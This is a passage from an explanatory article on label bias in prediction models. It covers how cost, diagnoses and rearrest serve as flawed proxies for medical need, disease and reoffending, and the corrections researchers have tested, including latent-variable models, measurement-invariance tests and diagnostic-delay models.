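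Obermeyer and colleagues describe the models' performance as notably similar across outcomes, which fits their results for avoidable cost better than their other results. The model trained on conditions predicted avoidable cost nearly as well as the one trained on total cost. But switching from cost to conditions lowered the high-risk group's share of total cost by about a quarter and raised its share of chronic conditions by about two-fifths. A hospital has to decide which of these outcomes it cares about, and it can't use a measure of accuracy to make that decision.

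The study's best-known figure, a rise in the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a different exercise, which used the original scores and involved no model training. The researchers picked a white patient above the 97th percentile and a Black patient below it, and compared their chronic conditions. If the Black patient had more, the two swapped places. The researchers repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy.

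This simulation uses the conditions patients turned out to have, which no model can know in advance. It also never adds very sick white patients from below the cut-off, as a list based only on health would. The 46.5% figure illustrates how large the gap in health was, but a hospital that retrained its model on chronic conditions should expect a figure closer to 26.7%.

### How much doctors corrected

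Most patients entered the programme only after a doctor had considered them, so in principle doctors could have made up for the flaw in the scores. They had met these patients and knew things about them that insurance claims don't include.

The programme enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. To see how doctors' choices had affected that share, the researchers simulated a programme that enrolled the same number of people from each percentile of the score but chose them at random. In the simulation, 18.3% of those enrolled were Black. The difference is less than one percentage point and was not statistically significant in the study's test (p = 0.83).

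The doctors also did little to select sicker patients of either race. The people enrolled accounted for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.4% for the random draw. If the hospital had instead picked the patients with the most predicted conditions within each percentile, those patients would have accounted for 6.4% of the conditions, and 26.9% of them would have been Black.

Doctors' judgment should not be blamed for all of this, because enrolment also depended on which practice a patient attended, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether their insurance had been continuous. A doctor may also have had good reasons to choose someone with fewer conditions, for example because that patient was more likely to answer the nurses' calls. Still, human review changed very little here, and a hospital that relies on it to correct a flawed proxy should check whether it has any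 effect.

### If the programme exists to save money

This analysis assumes that the target is medical need. A health system could reply that it pays for these programmes partly to reduce spending, and that it can save the most on patients who will cost the most. On that view, cost is the target outcome, Y equals Y*, and the model has no measurement error.

Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice of cost as a measure of medical need reasonable, and note that it was usual in the industry. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used models of this kind, including the one in the study, on how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar models. Cost is also easy to get, since every insurance claim records it. Mullainathan suggests a less deliberate reason as well. He says people in the field often use "utilization"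 (how much care someone consumes) and "health" interchangeably.

Total cost is an imperfect target even for a health system that only wants to save money. A patient with an expensive operation already booked will cost a great deal, and a nurse can do little to change that. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care programmes work mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. The system should therefore look for avoidable costs. In the retraining experiment, the model trained to predict avoidable costs was better at finding them than the total-cost model (21.5% against 18.7%), and its highest-risk group was 21.0% Black instead of 14.1%. Even a hospital with no interest in equity thus had a reason to change the label, and doing so would have reached about 50% more Black patients.

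Avoidable cost can differ from the money a programme would save. The programme needs an estimate of its causal effect on each patient, meaning how much their health or spending would change if they joined. The industry assumes that the people with the greatest need benefit most. That may often be right, but someone with advanced illness might gain less than someone whose diabetes has only just become poorly controlled.

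The goals of saving money and meeting need also conflict for some patients. A person who has gone without treatment for years has cost little. If a nurse finds the untreated illness, spending on that person may well go up, which is a success for a programme that exists to meet need.

### Health as a latent variable

Replacing cost with a count of chronic conditions exchanges one proxy for another. Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes*, point out that removing a racial gap in one proxy does not guarantee that the others will have no gap. They suggest estimating health as a "latent variable" from several observable measures, called indicators, as psychologists do for constructs such as anxiety.

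They used eight indicators from the hospital's data: the number of chronic conditions, blood pressure, blood sugar, anaemia, kidney function, cholesterol, total cost and avoidable cost. The measurement model has one equation for each indicator,

Yⱼ = mⱼ + kⱼ · Y* + eⱼ,

where j runs from 1 to 8. The number kⱼ, called the loading, shows how strongly the indicator responds to health, and eⱼ is whatever else affects it. A further equation predicts Y* from what the hospital knew about the patient the year before. The computer estimates all the equations together, so the prediction model is trained on the latent variable and never on cost alone.

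The method assumes conditional independence, which means that among people with the same true health, one indicator should give no information about another. A laboratory error in someone's cholesterol result, for instance, shouldn't make their blood pressure reading more likely to be wrong. Whatever the indicators have in common then comes from health, and the model can separate it from the errors. Psychologists reason the same way when they treat agreement between two supervisors as a sign of true performance. In both cases, the reasoning fails when the errors share a cause. If poor access to care reduces both a patient's bills and the number of diagnoses on file, the model will count part of that shared effect as good health.

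Boeschoten and colleagues included race when they estimated the model. When making predictions, they set race to the same value for everyone, so that patients who differed only in race would get the same score.

They compared three scores by measuring how many fewer conditions white patients had than Black patients with the same score. The difference was 0.96 with an ordinary cost prediction, 0.58 with a cost prediction that made the same adjustment for race, and 0.05 with the latent variable. The 95% confidence interval for the last difference included zero.

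That is a large improvement, but the test was easy. The number of conditions was one of the eight indicators, so the latent score was partly built to agree with it. The comparison shows that the score is fair with respect to diagnosed conditions, but whether it is fair with respect to health depends on how well the diagnoses reflect health.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a test that bears on this. An indicator is invariant if it behaves alike in every group, meaning that people with the same true health get the same result on average, whichever group they belong to. To check, an analyst adds a term for group membership to that indicator's equation:

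Yⱼ = mⱼ + kⱼ · Y* + dⱼ · G + eⱼ,

where G is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. If dⱼ is zero, group membership adds nothing once health is known. If it isn't, the indicator favours one group. In school testing, this is how examiners look for a question that is harder for girls than for boys of equal ability, and they call the problem differential item functioning.

Cost failed the test because adding the term made the model fit significantly better. The estimate of d was 0.198 on a logarithmic scale, which means that care for white patients cost about 22% more than care for Black patients at the same estimated level of health (e^0.198 ≈ 1.219). Avoidable cost and kidney function came close to passing, with estimates of −0.052 and −0.019 respectively. This result gives some support for using avoidable cost as a label, in addition to its advantage in the retraining experiment.

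The largest estimate, 0.453, was for the number of chronic conditions. Its direction is uncertain because the paper's text and its table caption differ on which group a positive number refers to. The text's version is more plausible because it fits the other evidence on cost. If the text is right, white patients also had more recorded conditions than Black patients with the same estimated health, while Black patients had higher blood pressure and blood sugar.

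This is to be expected if diagnosis, like spending, depends on access to care. A condition is counted only after a patient has seen a doctor, been tested and received a diagnosis. In *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) list documented diagnosis as a proxy for disease and cost as a proxy for need, and warn that a label may reflect too little testing rather than the disease itself.

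Cost is still a poor label for medical need even if diagnoses miss more illness in Black patients than in White patients. In that case, the true gap in health at the 97th percentile was wider than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8, and a perfect measure of need would probably put more Black patients in the highest-risk group than the 26.7% found with diagnoses. However, a model trained on diagnoses can still favour people who see doctors often. Laboratory results are a partial check because a blood sugar reading does not depend on anyone's opinion, but a doctor still has to order the test.

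Kraus and Kern (2024), in *Measurement Modeling of Predictors and Outcomes in Algorithmic Fairness*, considered it a mistake to use cost as an indicator of health and left it out. They built the latent variable from the other measures, which were chronic conditions, cholesterol, blood sugar, kidney function, blood pressure and anaemia. At equal scores, Black and white patients then had about the same number of conditions, the same cholesterol and the same kidney function. But Black patients had higher blood sugar and blood pressure, and the groups also differed on anaemia.

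Kraus and Kern advise against using a separate measurement model for each group to deal with uneven indicators. Separate models put each group on its own scale, with the same average score, and so erase any real difference in how ill the groups are. In their simulations, this made the risk scores less well calibrated. Prediction errors also grew, most of all for the smaller group when it made up about 15% of the population. In the hospital data, they tried separate scales only for past costs, as a predictor, and it made almost no difference. With or without separate scales, the model was considerably less accurate for Black patients, with an average squared error of about 1.0 for Black patients and 0.58 for white patients.

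A test of invariance cannot check all the indicators for bias at once, because the model estimates health from those same indicators. It can show that cost is inconsistent with the others, but not that the others are accurate. If poor access distorted every indicator in proportion to its loading, the indicators would still be consistent with one another, and the model would estimate Black patients to be healthier than they are. Someone therefore has to decide on medical grounds which indicator to trust.

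### Later tests on the released data

Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish patients' records, so they released a synthetic dataset that mimics their statistical patterns. Researchers now use it as a standard test dataset. For example, *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) uses it to examine whether leaving predictors out of a cost model can help.

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, examined what happens when a developer tries to fix a racial gap in predicted cost. They trained a cost model without race and found that, at the same score, white patients cost more than Black patients. Adding race as a predictor closed that gap near the 55th percentile, where the hospital starts referring patients to doctors, so anyone checking the new model against cost would have thought it an improvement. But it widened the gap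 in chronic conditions. Black patients cost less than their records suggest, so a model that uses race directly gives them lower scores.

Boeschoten and colleagues also gave their cost model access to race, but they set race to the same value for everyone when they made predictions, so the model could not use it to lower anyone's score. The gap in conditions shrank. How a model uses race therefore matters, as well as whether race is in the data.

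Mhasawade and colleagues acknowledge that their method can identify a biased proxy only if at least one unbiased proxy is available. They treated chronic conditions as the unbiased proxy, but the results on measurement invariance make that assumption doubtful.

The programme may also change the proxy. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023), by Guerdan and colleagues, treats high cost as a proxy for having many chronic conditions and splits both measures at the 55th percentile. In the whole dataset, the false positive rate was 0.37 and the false negative rate was 0.38. If those rates were the same for everyone, a 10-percentage-point increase in a patient's chance of having many chronic conditions would raise their chance of high cost by only 2.5 points, because the slope would be 1 − 0.37 − 0.38 = 0.25.

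Among the 452 records of enrolled patients, the rate of false records rose to 0.64 and the rate of missed cases fell to 0.13. The researchers attribute this to closer supervision leading to more care, and so to higher bills, for patients who are no sicker than before. They caution that the hospital did not choose patients for the programme at random, so the enrolled patients may have differed in other ways. If the explanation is right, a developer who retrains a cost model on data from a running programme will overstate the needs of people already in it.

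*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to screen labels before training a full model. Its method, AEquity, uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record and then tries to reconstruct it. AEquity estimates how many records the network needs to learn what a group of patients looks like, based on how the reconstruction improves as the network is trained on more records. It makes this estimate separately for the Black and white patients whom a given label puts at high risk. If the label means the same thing in both groups, the two estimates should be similar.

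With only 1,024 records, the method flagged total cost. The estimates differed by 0.47 on a base-2 log scale, so one group needed about 39% more records than the other. For chronic conditions, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. But among low-risk patients, the groups differed on every label, including chronic conditions.

AEquity requires few resources and could serve as an early warning. But finding a difference between two groups does not establish its cause, as Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge. Two groups of high-risk patients might differ only because they have different illnesses. AEquity could also miss a faulty label if the label were wrong in the same way for both groups. The method would have given the hospital reason to question cost as a measure of need, but it would not have shown that chronic conditions were a good measure.

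All these studies use synthetic data based on the same hospital's patients, so their agreement about cost isn't independent confirmation. There is better evidence that the problem is general. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found a similar racial gap in models trained on a nationally representative survey, and the manufacturer of the original model also provided evidence.

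### What developers and regulators have done

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. In 2019, they planned to develop better measures of health together, without pay for the researchers, and use them in a future version of the product.

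The trial shows that a developer can remove most of this gap without new statistical methods or new patients. Like the latent variable, though, the 84% reduction is measured using diagnosed conditions, so the fix may have done less for undiagnosed illness.

Regulators have mostly addressed the problem through general rules on discrimination and data quality. In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a final rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act that forbids health care organisations to discriminate through clinical algorithms. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to test for bias, but an amendment postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026).

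Rules of this kind will catch a flawed proxy only if someone tests the model against a different outcome. American and European medicines regulators stress in their guidance that training data should represent the patients a system will serve. Gulamali and colleagues object that representative data are not enough, because a bad choice of outcome can produce bias even when the data are diverse. For example, the manufacturer's national dataset covered millions of patients, and the gap was still there.

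Adebamowo and colleagues would question the choice of outcome before anyone trains a model. They have written ten prompts that ethics committees, journal editors and other reviewers could use to ask researchers to justify that choice as well as the accuracy of the predictions.

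## Diagnosed diabetes as a measure of diabetes

The hospital's records could not show how much illness doctors had failed to diagnose, but researchers can measure this for diabetes in the United States. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), run by the government, asks a representative sample of people whether a health professional has ever told them they have diabetes, and also tests their blood. The answer to the question is the proxy outcome, Y. The target outcome, Y*, is having diabetes, which the blood test measures approximately.

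In the 2021–2023 NHANES, 11.3% of American adults had a diabetes diagnosis, and another 4.5% had blood sugar in the diabetic range but no diagnosis (Gwira, Fryar and Gu, 2024, *Prevalence of Total, Diagnosed, and Undiagnosed Diabetes in Adults*). The chance of a diagnosis depends partly on access to care. In another analysis of NHANES, *Undiagnosed Diabetes in U.S. Adults*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2022) estimate that 16% of people with diabetes who have health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 29% of those without insurance. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) cite these estimates in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*.

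### How a screening rule treats uninsured people

Suppose a clinic can't test everybody's blood, so it offers a test to anyone with a predicted risk of 15% or more. The developer trained the clinic's model on diagnoses, with insurance status among the predictors. Two people each have a 20% chance of having diabetes, but only one of them has insurance. If there are no false diagnoses, the model predicts (1 − b) times the true risk, where b is again the share of missed cases:

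Insured: 0.84 × 20% = 16.8%

Uninsured: 0.71 × 20% = 14.2%

The clinic tests the first person but not the second. An insured person qualifies for testing once their true risk reaches 17.9%, while an uninsured person qualifies only at 21.1%.

This calculation assumes that the same share of mild and serious cases goes undiagnosed. But someone with very high blood sugar is more likely to feel ill and go to a doctor. Mikhaeil and colleagues therefore included severity in their measurement model.

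### A model with two bars for diagnosis

The model starts with a latent variable, S, for the severity of a person's diabetes:

S = β · x + u,

where x is what the survey knows about the person, β is the set of weights on those characteristics, and u is random variation with a logistic (roughly bell-shaped) distribution. A person has diabetes if S is zero or more. So far this is ordinary logistic regression, the usual method for predicting a yes/no outcome, written in terms of a hidden quantity.

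A diagnosis requires more severe disease than that:

Y* = 1 if S ≥ 0,

Y = 1 if S ≥ t + r.

The bar, t, is 0.21 for insured people and 0.38 for uninsured people. The small amount r varies from person to person and represents factors such as a reluctance to see doctors. Neither t nor r can be negative, so everyone with a diagnosis in the model has diabetes.

Mikhaeil and colleagues set the bars from the published estimates. About 14% of adults had diabetes, and the researchers calculated how far the bar would have to rise for 16% or 29% of those people to fall below it. Their calculation leaves out r, which raises the bar by about 0.08 on average. In the published model, doctors therefore seem to miss about 22% and 33% of cases, somewhat more than the estimates suggest.

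Leaving r aside, the effect of a bar is easy to state in terms of odds (the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen). A bar of t multiplies the odds by exp(−t), so

odds of diagnosis = exp(−t) × odds of diabetes.

The multiplier is 0.81 with insurance and 0.68 without. For the two people with a true risk of 20%, the odds of diabetes are 0.25, so the chance of diagnosis in the model is 16.9% with insurance and 14.6% without. These are close to the earlier figures, but the two methods differ more at very high and very low risks. In this model, doctors miss only about 16% of cases among uninsured people with a 60% risk, because many of those cases are severe, but 31% among those with a 3% risk.

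Taking logarithms shows why diagnoses alone can't supply the bars:

log odds of diagnosis = β · x − t.

A regression on diagnoses that includes insurance status estimates the two terms on the right as a single combined term. If uninsured people have few diagnoses, they may have less diabetes or face a higher bar for diagnosis, and both explanations fit the data equally well. This is the same identification problem as before, and resolving it requires outside information. If the bar is 0.21 for insured people and 0.38 for uninsured people, the regression's weight on being uninsured is too low by 0.17.

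### Results with the right bars and with the wrong ones

Mikhaeil and colleagues compared their measurement model with two ordinary regressions on diagnoses. They checked the predictions against blood tests, which none of these models had used in training. Both regressions underestimated the risk of diabetes. Including insurance status worsened the underestimate for uninsured people, because the regression treated their missing diagnoses as evidence of good health. The measurement model was well calibrated for both groups, and its predictions closely matched those of a regression trained on the blood tests.

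Overall measures of accuracy improved only slightly. The share of people the models classified correctly rose from 85.8% to 86.2%, and the squared error of the predicted probabilities fell from 0.206 to 0.202. Most people are far from any cut-off, so a correction that matters a great deal to someone near 15% makes little difference to the average.

The test was also favourable because the data and the estimates used to set the bars came from the same survey. The data covered 2011 to 2018, and the estimates came from blood tests taken between 2011 and 2020. The result is good evidence that the right bars correct the predictions, but much weaker evidence that an analyst could find the right bars for a hospital or country without such a survey.

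Mikhaeil and colleagues reported the effects of wrong assumptions only for a simulated model of arrests, not for diabetes. In that simulation, the predictions became less accurate and could again be biased. The screening example still allows a rough check for diabetes. The uninsured person's predicted risk of 14.2% means a true risk of 17.8% if doctors miss 20% of cases, 20% if they miss 29%, and 23.7% if they miss 40%. All three are above the clinic's threshold. The person should get a test as long as doctors miss more than 5.3% of cases, so the clinic doesn't need to know the exact share to make this decision.

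A wrong assumption about the share of cases doctors miss might change the testing decision for some people. Suppose doctors miss only 10% of cases among uninsured people, but the analyst assumes 29%. A person with a true risk of 12% then gets a corrected risk of 15.2% and an unnecessary test. Analysts can easily check how sensitive the results are to this share when it is an explicit number, whereas an ordinary regression on diagnoses leaves it fixed at zero.

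### Which blood test counts as the truth

The number of missed cases depends on how researchers define diabetes. Gwira and colleagues count a person as undiagnosed if either fasting blood sugar or HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over a longer period, is high. By that definition, slightly more than a quarter of people with diabetes don't have a diagnosis.

Doctors, however, normally confirm a high result before diagnosing diabetes, since a single reading may be high by chance. Fang and colleagues therefore tried two stricter definitions. The undiagnosed share in 2017–2020 was 17.8% when they adjusted for how much each test varies within the same person, and 9.5% when they required both tests to be high.

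The two tests often disagree. *Global variation in diabetes diagnosis and prevalence*, which combines 117 population studies, found that only 29% to 39% of people whose diabetes was first detected in a survey were high on both. So analysts have to choose a measurement model for Y* even here, where the truth is supposed to be available. The 16% and 29% used for the bars come from the middle definition. The strictest definition would give lower bars and a smaller correction.

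### How long a diagnosis takes

UK Biobank can show whether missed cases of diabetes are later diagnosed, which a one-time survey can't. It took blood from volunteers when they enrolled between 2006 and 2010, whether or not a doctor saw any need for it, and then followed their medical records. *The impact of population-level HbA1c screening on reducing diabetes diagnostic delay* (Young, McGovern and colleagues, 2023) identified 1,703 participants whose HbA1c indicated diabetes but who hadn't been diagnosed. Half of them had a clinical diagnosis within 2.2 years, and nearly 88% had one by the end of follow-up, which lasted about seven years.

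Diabetes is one of the better-recorded conditions. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 186,449 participants for diagnosis codes or relevant prescriptions. The table shows how many people with an abnormal result had neither at enrolment, and how many of those had a code or prescription five years later.

| Condition suggested by the blood test | No record at enrolment | Recorded within five years |
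|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 19% | 81% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 32% | 55% |
| Anaemia | 62% | 31% |

Some of these gaps may reflect sound judgment, since a doctor can decide that a borderline result doesn't need a diagnosis. Consistent with this, doctors recorded anaemia within five years for 23% of people just below the haemoglobin threshold and 54% of those furthest below it. But even after two abnormal results in primary care, at least 90 days apart, only 24% of people had a record of anaemia within the following year.

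Delayed diagnosis also means that a model that predicts new diagnoses is partly predicting when doctors will detect diabetes that patients already have. Among participants whose first record of diabetes appeared in the year after enrolment, 48% already had HbA1c in the diabetic range when they enrolled.

Using diagnoses to measure diabetes does the most harm in case finding, where the aim is to choose which undiagnosed people to test. Suppose neither person in the screening example has a diagnosis. Among 1,000 insured people like the first, 200 have diabetes and 168 of them have been diagnosed, so 32 of the remaining 832 people, or 3.8%, have undiagnosed diabetes. Among 1,000 uninsured people like the second, 58 of the 858 without a diagnosis, or 6.8%, have diabetes. A clinic that can test only one of the two should test the uninsured person, but the model trained on diagnoses ranks the insured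 person first.

Jeong and colleagues measured this effect directly. They trained one set of models on recorded diagnoses and another on the enrolment blood tests, then used each model to pick the tenth of participants without a recorded diagnosis who were most worth testing. With gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, the models trained on diagnoses found 26% fewer cases of diabetes, 23% fewer of kidney disease and 29% fewer of anaemia than those trained on blood tests. The gap for diabetes grew to 32% when the researchers counted only clearly high HbA1c, so borderline results don't explain it.

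Choosing between models by how well they predict later diagnoses can also lead to the wrong choice. For anaemia, the model trained on later diagnoses was better at predicting later diagnoses than the model trained on blood tests, but worse at detecting low haemoglobin. For diabetes, which doctors record fairly quickly, later diagnoses were a reasonable substitute for the blood test.

A developer with blood tests for even a sample of patients may not need a measurement model. Jeong and colleagues assumed that only a random tenth of the training participants had blood tests. For diabetes and kidney disease, a model trained directly on that tenth did as well as a corrected model, and for anaemia it did better.

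### Estimating the delay from the stage at diagnosis

Most health systems have no blood test results for people whom doctors saw no reason to test. In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the missed cases from ordinary records, using how advanced a disease is at diagnosis. If a group is mostly diagnosed at a late stage, doctors have probably been testing that group too rarely.

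One approach uses a hidden Markov model, which describes something that moves through stages nobody sees directly, where the next stage depends only on the current one. An example is chronic kidney disease, which has no symptoms early on. In each six-month period, a person has no disease, early disease or late disease, and can only stay at the same stage or get worse. The chance of a test depends on the person's stage and characteristics. A test reveals the true stage, and a positive result is a diagnosis. Fitting the model means finding the rates of disease, progression and testing that best explain everyone's sequence of tests and diagnoses.

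Among 123,460 UK Biobank participants, in each period, people with early disease had an estimated 12.5% chance of moving to the late stage, but those without disease or with early disease had on average only a 2.5% chance of being tested. At that rate of testing, a patient with early disease has roughly a one in six chance of being diagnosed before the late stage. Having diabetes multiplied the odds of being tested by about ten, which would raise that chance to more than half. Women's odds of being tested were 31% lower than men's.

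To fill in the missing diagnoses, the model next estimates the chance that each undiagnosed person would have been diagnosed if doctors had tested them as readily as a reference group. Here, that group is white men with diabetes, high blood pressure and cardiovascular disease who live outside the most deprived areas. The researchers drew new outcomes from these probabilities and trained an ordinary prediction model on them. The new label still represents a diagnosis rather than the disease itself, but one made under close monitoring.

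They judged the result by the observed-to-expected ratio, the number of cases that occurred divided by the number predicted. For people without diabetes, a model trained on the original diagnoses had a ratio of 1.55, meaning that 55% more cases occurred than it predicted. Training on the new outcomes lowered the ratio to 1.01. For people with diabetes, whom doctors already watched closely, the ratio fell from 1.13 to 1.01.

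The "observed" cases in these figures include those that the hidden Markov model filled in, so a ratio near 1 shows that the final model learned the corrected outcomes, but not that those outcomes are right. Jeong and colleagues point out that the method does not use the kidney-function measurements that UK Biobank took at enrolment, so an independent check should be possible.

Simulations are a better test because the researchers know the truth. When all the assumptions held, the correction moved the ratio in the underdiagnosed group from 1.34 to 1.01. When the tests missed 10% of early cases and 5% of late ones, the correction only brought the ratio to 1.20. When the disease progressed 30% faster in the underdiagnosed group, it overcorrected to 0.90. Late diagnoses can come from rare testing or fast progression, and the model attributes them to rare testing because it assumes that everyone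 progresses at the same rate. This assumption takes the place of the outside research used for the diabetes bars.

### Whether the model can tell the groups apart

Underdiagnosis in one group affects a model's predictions differently depending on whether the model can recognise members of that group. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, tested this on skin photographs, retinal images and chest X-rays. In the training data, they relabelled 25% of the diseased people in one group as healthy, then tested the models on the original labels. They also measured how well a model could identify the group from the image, with AUCs ranging from 0.64 for sex from a retinal image to 0.99 for sex from a chest X-ray.

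When that AUC was below 0.9, the false labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as the AUC rose, while the other group lost little.

A formula helps to explain this. Let g(x) be the probability that image x comes from the underdiagnosed group. If images that look alike carry the same risk in both groups, the model learns

P(Y = 1 | x) = (1 − b · g(x)) · P(Y* = 1 | x).

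With b at 25% and two groups of equal size, a model whose predictors distinguish the groups gives predictions that are 25% too low for one group and correct for the other. If the predictors don't distinguish them, g(x) is 0.5 for everybody and all predictions are 12.5% too low. In that case, a cut-off of 50% misses only people whose true risk is between 50% and 57%, who may be few.

The error therefore remains, but everyone shares it. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (Stanley, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) showed that it can still do harm. Its models sorted mammograms into dense and non-dense breast tissue. The researchers took one group at a time and relabelled as non-dense 30% of its patients in the less extreme of the two dense categories. Some groups were random, so no model could tell them apart. Others consisted of images from one manufacturer's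 machines, and a model could identify these groups perfectly.

Each model's cut-off was set so that 10% of the non-dense images in a separate validation set would be false alarms. With random groups and correct validation labels, the model still found about 91% of dense images. When the validation labels had the same errors as the training labels, the share fell to 83% in all three random groups. Dense images mislabelled as non-dense count as false alarms when the model flags them, so keeping the rate at 10% requires a higher cut-off. Comparing the groups would not have revealed the problem, because the share fell equally in all of them.

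The size of the group also matters. One manufacturer, Hologic, supplied 89% of the images. When its images had the false labels, the model found 89.8% of its dense cases with a cut-off based on correct labels and 51.8% with a cut-off based on flawed ones. Correct validation labels hardly helped for Fujifilm, which supplied under 3% of the images. The model found 75.0% of Fujifilm's dense cases, down from 92.3%, because a single cut-off mostly suits the majority. A small set of reliable labels may therefore correct the cut-off for a large group but do little for a small one.

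In the diabetes example, a model that includes insurance status can distinguish insured from uninsured people perfectly. Suppose the developer leaves it out, and one in five people with the same other characteristics is uninsured. An insured and an uninsured person with those characteristics then both get a prediction of 16.3%, the weighted average of 16.8% for insured people and 14.2% for uninsured people, and the clinic tests both. The prediction is still too low for both. Other predictors, such as income, may also partly indicate who is insured.

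### Using group membership to correct the error

The measurement model gives an uninsured person a higher score than a regression on diagnoses would, because they are uninsured. Few people are likely to object to that, but the same method could adjust for race or sex. Mikhaeil and colleagues warn that this may violate the doctrine of "no disparate treatment", for which they cite the US Constitution's Equal Protection Clause. They don't think this tension has a general solution, and they decline to recommend their method for general use.

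Leaving out the protected characteristics avoids the legal question but may not fix the predictions. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried a kidney model without ethnicity, sex or deprivation, and the ratio for people without diabetes stayed at 1.55. This is unsurprising because the model still included diabetes, the main influence on testing. In their simulation, the omitted characteristic was the only source of unequal testing, but leaving it out improved the ratio only slightly, from 1.34 to 1.30. A developer could also use group membership to correct the training outcomes and then leave it out of the final model, but neither team tested this.

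Correcting the bias also requires an ethical choice about which differences between groups to keep. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues keep differences in how often people get the disease, whatever their cause, and remove differences in how often doctors test for it. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, argue that every method of correcting bias requires such a choice, along with causal assumptions that the data can't confirm. The choice Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues made seems reasonable for a screening programme, because people who have kidney disease as a result of poverty need the test as much as anyone else who has it.

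Disadvantaged groups do not always have the most missed cases. In UK Biobank, 57% of non-white participants with anaemia already had a record of it at enrolment, compared with 36% of white participants, and the most deprived participants also had more complete records than the least deprived. An analyst who raised these groups' scores on the assumption that more of their cases were missed would have increased the error.

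Training a model on measured outcomes can still be contentious. When Jeong and colleagues trained their diabetes model on blood tests instead of diagnoses, it found 89% of the undiagnosed cases among non-white participants, up from 32%, and just as many as before among white participants. But it selected for testing 74% of the non-white participants who had no recorded diagnosis, and only about 3% of those selected had HbA1c in the diabetic range. Some of that 3% may not have had diabetes, because HbA1c tends to be higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar. A health service might well accept finding about three probable cases per 100 tests, since a blood test is cheap and does little harm.

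## Rearrest as a measure of reoffending

American judges and parole boards use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial, how long a sentence to impose and when to grant parole. The target outcome, Y*, is whether a person will reoffend. No test can detect an unreported crime the way a blood test can detect undiagnosed diabetes. Developers have only police and court records, and most scores use a new arrest as the proxy outcome, Y.

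### What the scores predict

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a score used in decisions about release before trial. It uses nine facts about a defendant to estimate the chances of three events: failing to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent crime. APPR's *How It Works*, a guide from an organisation that promotes the score, names these outcomes accurately, but other documents are less precise. For example, the University of New Mexico's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* (2025) describes a new arrest as "new criminal activity", which a judge could easily take to mean reoffending.

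COMPAS, a commercial score made by Northpointe (now Equivant), has the same ambiguity. Its manual defines recidivism as a new misdemeanour or felony "offense" within two years, but Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, point out that the data behind the score record arrests. They add that bail judges and parole boards worry mainly about violent crime, whereas the label counts any misdemeanour or felony. Someone likely to be caught with drugs but unlikely to hurt anyone can therefore get a high score.

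Prisons in Catalonia have used a system called RisCanvi since 2009. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) studies it and notes that a return to prison, another common stand-in for reoffending, does not always mean that the person has committed a new crime.

### Why arrests and offences differ

Many crimes never lead to an arrest. The victim may not tell the police, the police may not find the offender, or an officer may give a warning instead. Police can also arrest someone who has not offended. In the notation used so far, b is the share of reoffenders whom police do not arrest, and a is the share of non-reoffenders whom police arrest.

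Both rates can depend on the type of crime. A violent crime usually has a victim who can report it and describe the attacker. Drug possession has no such victim, so detection depends on whom the police stop and where they patrol. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

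Differences like this can make an unfair score look fair. Suppose police rearrest 30% of the people in each of two groups and make no false arrests. If they catch 50% of the reoffenders in group A and 60% in group B, the true rates of reoffending are

Group A: 0.30 / 0.50 = 60%

Group B: 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%

Members of group B reoffend less than members of group A, but 30% of each group is rearrested, so a score that gives everyone a 30% risk is perfectly calibrated for rearrest in both groups. An auditor who compared the scores with rearrest rates in each group would find nothing wrong.

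The gap in detection distorts individual scores just as missed diagnoses did for uninsured patients. If one person from each group has a 50% chance of reoffending, the person from group A gets a score of 25% and the person from group B gets 30%. False arrests can make this worse. If police also arrest 5% of the people in group B who have not reoffended, a 30% rearrest rate in that group corresponds to a true reoffending rate of (0.30 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05), or about 45%.

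### The dispute over COMPAS

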